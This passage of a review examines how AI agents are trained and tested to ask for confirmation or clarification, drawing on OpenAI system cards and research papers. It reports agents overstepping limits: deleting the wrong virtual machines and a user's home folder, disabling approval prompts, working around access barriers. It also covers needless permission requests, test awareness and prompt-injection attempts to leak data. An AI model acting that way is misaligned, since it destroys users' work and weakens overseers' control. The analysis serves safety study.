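OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on the missing skill by having it revert its own changes after long attempts while protecting "implicit" simulated user work, which presumably means work that nobody had pointed out to it. The preservation score rose from 0.08 to 0.53, while the avoidance score barely changed. The models also differ in other ways, since GPT-5.4 is general-purpose and GPT-5.3-Codex is specialized for coding, but the improvement was in the skill OpenAI had added to training.

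GPT-5.4 still left something to clean up in most cases. Assuming a reversion counts as perfect only if the user's work survives, GPT-5.4 removed all of its own changes in only about a third of the cases where it preserved the user's work, while GPT-5.5 did so in about nine in ten. But GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these tasks, though OpenAI describes them as challenging and they are probably much harder than typical use.

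If training with one simulated user can teach an agent to tolerate edits without teaching it to undo its own work safely, designers shouldn't expect training on a single permission setting to prepare the agent for other settings. They would have to test each situation separately.

### GPT-5.6 and the cautious prompt

According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting meant to stop them from overwriting users' work. Some of the rise from 0.76 to 0.88 may therefore have come from a prompt rather than the simulated edits. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting work without needing the extra prompting, while also making them more autonomous.

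The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 on avoidance, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same comparison. OpenAI fairly calls Sol's score slightly lower, but Sol failed about 40% more often. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

An agent that never edits anything can't overwrite anyone's work, so OpenAI added a measure that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, so Sol did no worse on this measure despite its greater autonomy. Each model completed only about half of the tasks in which it avoided overwriting.

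OpenAI also replayed internal coding sessions. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued from the same points, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls. Sol took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though such actions remained rare.

In one real internal session, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking. It killed active processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. Asking the user which machines they meant would have prevented this. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes an action is allowed unless something clearly prohibits it. An agent could well learn that assumption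 by training in a disposable container, but OpenAI doesn't trace it to any particular part of training.

OpenAI has also been trying to reduce unnecessary questions. It introduced GPT-5.5 as a model that asks for less guidance, and its evaluations of GPT-5.4 listed unnecessary requests for confirmation among deceptive behaviours. One GPT-5.6 evaluation counts asking for permission as task avoidance when the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation. This is reasonable because users who are asked too many questions may stop reading them. But apart from separate tests of confirmation in computer use, the published scores for these models don't show whether the agent asks when it should.

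### The deleted files

Within days of the GPT-5.6 card's publication on 9 July 2026, users began reporting serious data losses. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes two reports. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said the system had deleted almost every file on a Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software developer using full-access mode, said GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted an entire production database. The OECD recorded the reports in a database of AI incidents as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

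Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. He said OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. The deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox (the restrictions on what its commands can touch) or auto-review (a second model that checks risky commands). The model would try to change a setting called `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then delete `$HOME` itself, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

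`$HOME` holds the location of the user's personal folder. Many programs keep their settings there, so an agent might point `$HOME` at a temporary folder before running some tests and delete that folder afterwards. If the change doesn't carry over to the clean-up command, that command deletes the real folder. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, so this is only one way the deletion could have happened. In a training container, the same mistake might not be penalized.

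The Decoder linked the deletions to the system card's account of a model that takes destructive actions instead of asking the user. That account fits the deletion of the virtual machines better than the deletion of `$HOME`. Sol couldn't find the machines the user had named, so it had an obvious reason to ask. An agent trying to delete its own temporary folder has no such reason, and even one that usually asks before deleting files might not do so.

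The harness could have caught the mistake. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can by default write only to the active workspace and asks for approval to edit files elsewhere. Full access removed this protection, so files outside the workspace were safe only if the model got the command right.

The `$HOME` error probably doesn't account for all the reported data loss. It wouldn't explain the loss of a production database unless the database was stored in the home folder. At least one user also made a similar complaint about an earlier model. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 said that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and that it started deleting the whole drive, removing about 700 GB.

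### OpenAI's response

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said such incidents were extremely rare but that the system shouldn't behave this way even in full-access mode. OpenAI planned to update the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. Sottiaux also promised to explain the cause in detail.

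Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix on 20 August. Daily News' summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists three measures: instructions not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and additional RL safety training.

The summary doesn't describe the tasks or the reward in this training. The training could have taught the model to handle temporary folders correctly, to avoid broad deletion commands, or to ask before using them. Only the last would teach it to confirm. Since the instructions and checks changed too, a fall in deletions wouldn't show how much the training contributed.

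### GPT-6

The alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer include overwrite or reversion scores, so they don't show whether Astra is better at working around a user's edits. In related tests in simulated workplace applications such as email and project management, Sol's rate of destructive actions was 2.9% and Astra's was 0.0%, before either model received a policy on when to seek confirmation.

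OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, 53% fewer. In one of Astra's continuations, the user wanted a helper to look for failing code checks every hour and fix them. Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and, without asking the user, turned off the per-action approval prompts that might have caught a later mistake.

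Astra is clearly better than Sol at stopping when blocked. One test starts just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after training Astra, so the improvement doesn't come from training on the test.

Keeping track of permission over a long period remains difficult. OpenAI tested Astra in dots, its always-on agents, by changing the environment partway through a task. Astra passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which its permissions explicitly changed. Another test, like the reversion test, required the agent to keep track of what it was allowed to change. It worked through a series of tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. When the number of tasks between the first and last rose from five to ten, the rate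 of moderate overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

Some of these improvements may reflect awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. However, this could miss tasks where a model was aware of the test but its reasoning didn't show it.

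According to OpenAI's launch page for Astra, the model can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters but waits for a decision on consequential ones. An agent that behaved like this could ask about the user's 1 March edit and finish the unrelated code in the meantime. The page gives examples of this behaviour but no figures for how often it happens.

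The system card also includes a less reassuring test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra attempted difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions, but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, much as the shop agent acted on an inaudible reply. In some of these cases, Astra had correctly identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute hasn't yet established how much this affected its decisions.

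## OpenAI's computer-use agents: from one confirmation rule to adjustable rules

Codex works mainly with files and commands. OpenAI also makes agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and moving a cursor, to order groceries or send email for a user. It has trained these agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions since the first one came out in January 2025. At first, OpenAI trained the model to follow a single built-in rule about when to ask. In March 2026, it began training its models to follow written rules that can differ from product to product. Of the training methods companies have disclosed, this comes closest to varying the permission rules.

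### Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a web browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview. Supervised training taught Operator to read the screen and click accurately. RL then taught it to reason, correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events.

To decide when Operator should ask, OpenAI distinguished the user's task from the actions it involves. Buying shoes is a task, and its actions include searching for shoes, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. Operator was supposed to ask before actions such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse a few tasks altogether, such as buying or selling stocks.

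On some sensitive sites, such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode was part of the product and didn't depend on the model's judgement, unlike confirmations, which the model had to decide to request.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to request. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

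The agent may have had all the information it needed and made a slip, so a clarifying question might not have prevented any of these mistakes. Confirmation can still help, because a user who sees the draft email might notice the wrong address.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation. The figure is close to the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation when it should have, so OpenAI may have assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about. That would be optimistic, because a user asked "Should I save the reminder?" could easily say yes without checking the date.

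### Measuring recall

OpenAI measured how reliably Operator asked by its recall:

recall = cases in which the agent asked for a required confirmation ÷ cases in which confirmation was required

On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator's average recall was 92%, so it took about 8% of those actions without asking. If a job contained ten such actions, each with the same independent chance of a miss, Operator would ask before all ten 43% of the time.

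ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser skills with a research tool, a command line and access to services such as Google Drive. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained it to ask before finalizing actions that affect the world outside the conversation. Its recall for these confirmations was 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for the GPT-4o version of Operator and 92.1% for a later version based on o3.

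OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Recall was higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document), and 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

Confirmations also protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. In one set of tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive data. An agent misled by such an attack may be sure that it is doing the right thing, so it might not ask for confirmation if it asks only when uncertain. A rule to ask before every email still gives the user a chance to stop the leak.

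Operator shows that an agent can go through RL and still ask for confirmation reliably. OpenAI published no comparison with a version that wasn't trained on confirmation, so the effect of RL without that training is unknown. OpenAI also didn't disclose whether it taught the habit through examples, rewards or both. The shop agent that Bao and colleagues trained had a written rule about confirmation but no reward for following it, and it became careless about the customer's answer.

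Confirmation may be easier than clarification to train without a simulated user. A grader can check whether the agent stopped and asked before pressing "Buy", and the episode can end there. But an agent trained only on such episodes would get no practice at handling the user's reply, which is where the shop agent had trouble.

### GPT-5.4 and written policies

By March 2026, OpenAI's models had become much better at using computers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating desktop software, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people.

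OpenAI changed its confirmation training for GPT-5.4. It trained the model to follow a platform policy for high-risk actions and a policy that developers can write for their own products, both supplied as text in the model's instructions, rather than training one policy into the model. This follows OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which platform rules outrank developers' rules and developers' rules outrank users'.

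OpenAI gives three reasons for the change. It can update the platform policy quickly when it finds a problem. Developers can adjust when the agent asks, which OpenAI presented at launch as a way to suit different risk tolerances. Users could eventually set their own policies, for example to make the agent stricter in some areas, though OpenAI didn't offer this at launch.

The company in the leap-day example might use such an agent to handle billing through a web page. The table shows two policies the company could write, assuming the platform policy always requires confirmation before the agent changes who can see customer records.

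| Action | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund $10 | Ask | Go ahead |
| Refund $2,000 | Ask | Ask |
| Email a customer a receipt | Ask | Go ahead |
| Let a colleague see customer records | Ask | Ask, because the platform policy requires it |

Under a single fixed policy, a model could learn to ask whenever it is about to press a refund button. When the policy varies, the correct behaviour at that button varies with it, so the model has to read the policy and apply it to the amount on the screen.

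Training teaches the model to follow the written policy only if the policy varies between episodes. If every episode included the same policy, the model could ignore the text, memorise the behaviour and score just as well. OpenAI therefore presumably trained GPT-5.4 on many policies, but it doesn't disclose how many, how it sampled them, whether any told the agent to act without asking, or how the reward treated unnecessary requests for confirmation.

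The most important omission is that OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the model on policies it hadn't seen in training. Developers will write rules that OpenAI never thought of, with odd exceptions and vague wording. Only a test with new policies can show whether a model that follows its training policies has learned to apply rules in general or has learned a set of familiar patterns.

### Scores for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

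OpenAI introduced an improved version of its confirmation test with GPT-5.4 and also ran it on earlier models. The table shows the scores, out of 1, that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5.

| Model | General confirmation | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
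| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking came out before the change in training and scored the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking on all three measures. So moving the rule into the instructions apparently didn't weaken confirmation, but the scores don't show an improvement either. The main benefit of the new method should be flexibility, which these scores don't measure. OpenAI doesn't say which policy the models received in the test, or whether it tried more than one.

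GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding specialist, has the lowest general score. This is consistent with heavy training on coding tasks weakening confirmation, but the evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways. The gap between 0.91 and 0.94 would also be only about two standard errors if the test had about 600 tasks, as Operator's did.

The scores are presumably still a form of recall, which doesn't count unnecessary requests. Imagine two agents that each take 1,000 actions, 100 of which require confirmation. Both ask before 94 of those 100, so their recall is 0.94. The first also asks before 10 of the other 900 actions, and the second before 400. About 90% of the first agent's requests are necessary, compared with 19% of the second's.

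OpenAI did publish measurements of both kinds of error for refusals. Operator refused harmful requests as reliably as GPT-4o on a standard test, but it avoided needless refusals in only 55% of the relevant cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The published confirmation scores include no similar measure of needless confirmation requests.

The confirmation scores also don't measure how often a model asks clarifying questions, which can change independently. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had identical confirmation scores in computer use, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context from users on one part of HealthBench, its test set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. This made GPT-5.4's answers more precise when it already had enough information, but it was worse at asking when information might be missing.

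### Unnecessary confirmations

GPT-5.1 Thinking had the opposite fault. OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking during an earlier study of how its models behave on real users' requests.

The GPT-5.4 card doesn't explain why an unnecessary request counts as deceptive. One possible reason is that asking for approval implies that the model can't continue without it. This is false if the user has already told the model to do the work, and the request can then serve as an excuse for not having done it. This reading is consistent with the GPT-5.6 evaluation that treats needless requests for permission as task avoidance. Still, "deceptive" seems the wrong word for a model that mistakenly believes it needs approval. Such a model is too cautious, and the remedy is to teach it when approval is required.

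To check for such behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took de-identified conversations representative of recent traffic, had the model replace the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI uses the rates it gets this way mainly to detect large changes, because the method is imperfect. The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the rates don't measure how often a computer-use agent asks when it shouldn't.

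OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 as needing less guidance, but its next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, asks more. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. The guide warns that this can make Astra stop when the user expects it to continue, and gives advice on "unnecessary approval pauses".

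Much of the advice consists of sample instructions that developers can give the model. In one, OpenAI suggests telling Astra to finish all the work the user has already authorized before it asks for anything. If the user wants to publish a website, Astra should build it first and ask for approval only to publish it. This seems better than just telling an agent to ask less, because the user gets one request, about something they can inspect, and the agent keeps working until then.

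The same sample instruction lets Astra do anything "strongly implied" by the task without asking permission. That is reasonable for routine work, but it leaves a lot to the model's interpretation. OpenAI blamed a permissive reading of instructions for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions. A developer who copies this wording into an agent with access to live systems may encourage the same kind of reading.

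Training a model to follow written rules has another side effect. OpenAI found that Astra is more sensitive to instructions in any file it reads, including project notes and "skills" (files with instructions for a particular kind of task). An unclear or conflicting sentence in such a file can make it pause early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check these files. It also suggests having Astra name the file and quote the instruction that made it pause, so that the user can tell a real requirement from the model's own interpretation.

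### GPT-6 Astra with and without a policy

OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives. It tested this behavior in realistic workplace applications, using deliberately difficult tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the default confirmation policy. The table shows the percentage of unintended outcomes for Astra and its predecessor.

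| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: no policy | Same, with policy | GPT-6 Astra: no policy | Same, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

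This is the best published evidence that a written policy changes what these models do, because OpenAI compared each model with and without the policy. The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. The overall rate also fell by more than half for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, from 19.7% to 7.2% for Luna and from 13.5% to 5.7% for Terra.

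Astra gained much less from the policy, mostly because it had less room to improve. Even without a policy, it did better than Sol did with one. Astra may have learned a default level of caution in training, which would be useful when a developer forgets to write a policy. It may also have recognized that some of the tests were tests, since its reasoning shows that it sometimes does so elsewhere.

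OpenAI compared results with a policy and without one, so they don't show whether the models can follow two different policies. A model that became more careful whenever its instructions contained the word "confirmation" could produce the same improvement. A stronger test would give the model a permissive policy and check that it stops asking about the actions the policy allows and still asks about the rest. The published results also don't include how often the models asked or how many tasks they completed.

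Sol's 7.4% rate of unauthorized transactions is surprisingly high, given that the four earlier models almost always asked before a financial transaction in OpenAI's confirmation test. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that asking before an obvious purchase is much easier than working out which purchases a complicated set of permissions allows.

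The figures in the table are for the previous generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as GPT-6.2 Sol.

### A separate policy for dots

OpenAI wrote a custom confirmation policy for dots, its always-on agents, because they start work on their own and run for long periods. OpenAI ran Astra on a harder selection of the workplace tests, once in dots with the custom policy and once in Codex with its default policy. The rate of severe misaligned behaviour was 0.84% in dots and slightly higher in Codex.

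This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing results for one model under two confirmation policies. The comparison is confounded because the software around the model also differed, and the policy had higher priority among the model's instructions in dots. The similar rates are reassuring about safety, but they don't show whether Astra asked at different times under the two policies, as it should have if their rules differed.

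With dots, OpenAI also used the flexibility it had wanted in March. Testers posed as coworkers, marketplaces and other agents, and tried to make dots leak information or exceed their instructions. In early tests, they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy and repeated selected scenarios, and the new wording reduced the problems in those scenarios. Some of them included instructions never to ask for permission and to work entirely independently. If the policy had been set during training, OpenAI would presumably have had to retrain the model to make the same correction.

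In another test, OpenAI ran an agent 100 times, each time sending it 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks intended to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly held back the risky action and either notified the user or asked what to do. An agent that works in the background can still involve its user, though the user may take hours to reply.

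OpenAI measured both kinds of error for auto-review, the second model that checks some of the agent's riskier commands. OpenAI created 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories and counted how many the reviewer rejected. It also replayed 5,000 ordinary requests from employees' dots and counted how many the reviewer denied. The reviewer was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. Publishing the same two figures for the agent's own confirmations would show whether it asks at the right times or only often.

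## Simulated users who answer questions at a cost

Unlike training an agent to confirm, training it to ask clarifying questions requires answers that help it finish the task. Researchers therefore add a simulated user that has facts the agent lacks and answers its questions.

HiL-Bench, the test by Trinh and colleagues, uses a simple simulated user. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and stored the answers where the agent can't read them. The agent can send a question through a tool, `ask_human`. A language model compares the question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the agent receives "irrelevant question". In the leap-day task, asking which date a 29 February subscription should renew on would return the date, but asking whether there is anything else to know would return "irrelevant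 question".

Each question has to carry a penalty, because otherwise the agent might as well ask about everything, including what it could find in the code.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a question costs *c*. Let *p* be the chance of success without asking and *q* the chance after hearing the answer. The agent scores *p* on average if it goes ahead and *q* − *c* if it asks first, so it should ask when:

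*q* − *c* > *p*

In the leap-day task the two dates are equally likely, so a guess succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5. Suppose the user's answer raises the chance of success to *q* = 0.9 rather than 1, because the agent could still make some other mistake. If *c* = 0.1, asking is worth 0.8, so the agent should ask, but if *c* = 0.5, asking is worth only 0.4 and the agent should guess. Asking and guessing are worth the same when *c* = *q* − *p*, which is 0.4 here.

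Without a user, *q* is no higher than *p*, so asking is the worse choice if it carries any penalty. The rule also covers questions the agent could answer itself. If the company's terms of service give the renewal date, reading them raises *p* to 0.9, and asking would then add nothing.

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) tested the effect of changing the cost. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short programming problems with vague, contradictory or missing requirements, and GPT-4o-mini answered its questions. They set a budget for the average number of questions per problem rather than fixing *c*. During training, a program raised *c* whenever the average went over budget and lowered it when the average fell below. The table gives the better of two runs at each budget.

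| Model | Questions per problem | Share of tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| Budget of 0.5 | 0.45 | 71.9% |
| Budget of 0.75 | 0.78 | 76.1% |
| Budget of 1 | 0.86 | 77.8% |

The other run with a budget of 0.5 passed 68.3%, so accuracy stayed about the same with half as many questions. Models trained with budgets of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained model, as the rule predicts when *c* is too high. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain.

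Not all of the improvement comes from better questions. The models trained on loose budgets improved even though those budgets barely limited their questions, so they had probably also become better at writing code from poor instructions. Each model was trained on a single budget without being told what it was, so none of them learned to ask more or less as the budget changed.

### Recovering hidden details

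Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, varied both how much information was missing and how many questions the agent could ask. They start from a more general form of the rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

If a task can only succeed or fail, this is *q* − *p*. The general form also covers tasks where a result can be partly right, such as generating an image from a user's description.

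The researchers used long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into at least 20 separate details, and a program hid between 1 and 15 of them, favouring the important ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request. In one example, the request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign. The simulated user had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.

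The assistant was Qwen3-8B. After its questions, it wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained:

reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

For each request, the training procedure compared 32 attempts, much as GRPO does. Questions carried no penalty, but if *k* details were missing, the assistant got exactly *k* questions, so a wasted question used up a chance to ask a better one.

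One version trained with a patient user who answered every question. Another trained with an impatient user who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. The table shows the share of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new requests. In the last row, the assistant decided when to stop asking, with a limit of 2*k* questions.

| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
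| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| *k* questions, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| *k* questions, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Free to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the gains that the researchers report.)

In the first row, which is the control, training barely changed how well the assistant guessed, so nearly all of the improvement came from its questions. In the last row, the untrained model recovered no more than it did without questions, which suggests that it hardly asks when it has the choice.

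Both trained versions also stopped asking too early when they could choose when to stop. With a patient user and an average of about 8.6 missing details, the patient-trained assistant asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were details, and the impatient-trained one asked 4.8 fewer. This is probably because training always made them keep asking until they reached the question limit or the user lost patience, so they practised choosing what to ask but had no practice deciding whether to ask.

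Training with impatient users also did not help the assistant deal with them, and it did slightly worse with them than the assistant trained with patient users. Mixed masking rates similarly failed to help in the customer-service experiment.

The trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer. The limit applied to the number of questions, so a longer question that drew out more detail still counted as one. Rajput and Vogelstein prevented this by counting every separate question inside a message. Li and colleagues, who built ClarEval, recommend penalizing excessive turns during training, which would encourage agents to put several questions in each message. That may suit users who would rather reply once, but longer messages also take more time to read.

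### Tests with 76 people

The same researchers then replaced the simulated user with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds in total. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each participant did some rounds with the untrained model and some with the patient-trained one.

Participants answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, yet the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photograph. Questioning improved the image-similarity score by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, at 440 seconds instead of 534, but participants read and wrote more, about 267 words instead of 195, because both questions and answers were longer.

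This is the best evidence that questioning learned from a simulated user carries over to people. But the effect on the images is hard to judge because the study used a similarity score and didn't ask participants whether they were happier with the result. Participants could also look at the target throughout, whereas someone who commissions software often doesn't know what they want until they see a draft. The assistant asked something every turn until the participant stopped it, so the study provides little evidence about whether it would ask at the right times on its own.

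The impatient simulated user's patience didn't depend on the quality of the questions, but the human participants stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough, which a future simulator could imitate.

### Rewards for turns and questions

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments with simulated users, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing what the user is thinking of. They trained agents in five of them at once and kept the other three for testing.

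UserRL has no fixed charge for a turn. Its best-performing reward instead discounts progress that comes later:

score of an attempt = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward earned on the first turn, *r*₂ on the second, and so on, and γ is at most 1. If one question delays success by one turn, asking is worth γ*q*, so the agent should ask when γ*q* > *p*. With the leap-day numbers and an illustrative γ of 0.9, asking is worth 0.81, which is still better than guessing.

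Discounting rewards instead of adding them up raised the average score across the eight environments from 0.508 to 0.565 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.466 to 0.527 for Qwen3-4B. The untrained 4B model scored 0.293. With discounting, the 8B agent was still earning rewards at turn 6.6 on average, compared with turn 6.2 under the simple sum, so discounting didn't make it stop conversing sooner.

Before RL, the agents learned from example conversations in which GPT-4o wrote both sides. Agents that skipped this stage stopped improving early. RL can reinforce useful questions only if the agent already asks them sometimes, so an agent that has almost stopped asking may need examples first.

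*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the questions directly. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic booking conversations that contained ambiguities. The model received one reward for setting out its reasoning and its question in the required format, and another for the question's quality, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged on points such as relevance and specificity. It received no reward for completing the booking.

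In simulated conversations, task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, evidently because well-chosen questions saved time later. But a simpler method that trained the model to prefer successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them reached 45.7% success, so the particular RL method added little.

SpeakRL also has no penalty for unnecessary questions, as the paper acknowledges. In the rule's terms, *c* is zero or negative, because a well-phrased question earns reward whether or not the agent needed the answer. This did no visible harm in conversations built around ambiguities, but in a coding product it might produce an agent that asks about everything.

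HiL-Bench's own score, Ask-F1, does discourage needless questions. It combines precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves). If each useful question resolves a different gap, the formula simplifies to:

Ask-F1 = 2 × gaps resolved ÷ (gaps in the task + questions asked)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps scores 0.8 if it asks five questions and about 0.15 if it asks 50. Under this formula, another question raises the score on average only if its chance of resolving a new gap is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 0.8 should therefore ask only if that chance is above 40%, while an agent that has asked nothing scores 0 and should ask if there is any chance of resolving a gap. Trinh and colleagues trained with a modified version of this score, so the trade-off in training may have been somewhat different.

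*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to list the gaps in advance. It compares how likely the agent's next action was given the user's reply with how likely it would have been if the reply were "No information found". The bigger the difference, the more credit the question gets. This credit counts most when all the attempts at a task score about the same, which is when GRPO has little to learn from. InfoPO beat GRPO-based methods by 14% to 16%. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) applies a similar idea to question answering.

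### Whether asking transfers to new tasks

If training teaches an agent to ask questions only in the tasks it trained on, developers would need a simulated user for every product. Results on whether asking transfers to new tasks are encouraging but uneven.

The transfer that Trinh and colleagues found between database queries and software tasks is the result most relevant to coding. However, both kinds of task used the same `ask_human` tool and left out information in the same way, so an agent could have learned that tasks with this tool always have something missing.

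UserRL's gains were smaller in environments the agents hadn't trained in. Qwen3-4B's score in travel planning, which it had trained on, rose from 0.14 to 0.51. In an unfamiliar environment that tests asking clarifying questions about vague requests, its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 (scores there can exceed 1). The untrained model was already good at this, so there was less to gain. The model improved more in an unfamiliar guessing game, from 0.49 to 0.61, but that test had only 41 items.

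Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, tested a simulated household robot. When a user asks for "the cup" and the robot finds several, it has to ask as few questions as possible to work out which one the user means. RL with rewards for good questions beat every alternative the researchers tried, by 40.3% in unfamiliar homes and by a smaller 19.1% on new tasks that required more questions than those in training.

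They also trained a robot that earned reward only for completing parts of the task. It could ask the same questions and get the same answers, but it performed close to random. So training with a user who answers doesn't always teach an agent to ask, even when it can't succeed reliably without the answers. The agent may also need a reward for asking questions, at least at first.

Every problem in Rajput and Vogelstein's experiment, every image request and every HiL-Bench task has something missing. This is a weakness in much of this work, because agents trained on such tasks get little practice at recognizing a complete instruction. GRIL's mathematics problems are a better model in this respect, since half of them were complete.

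### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

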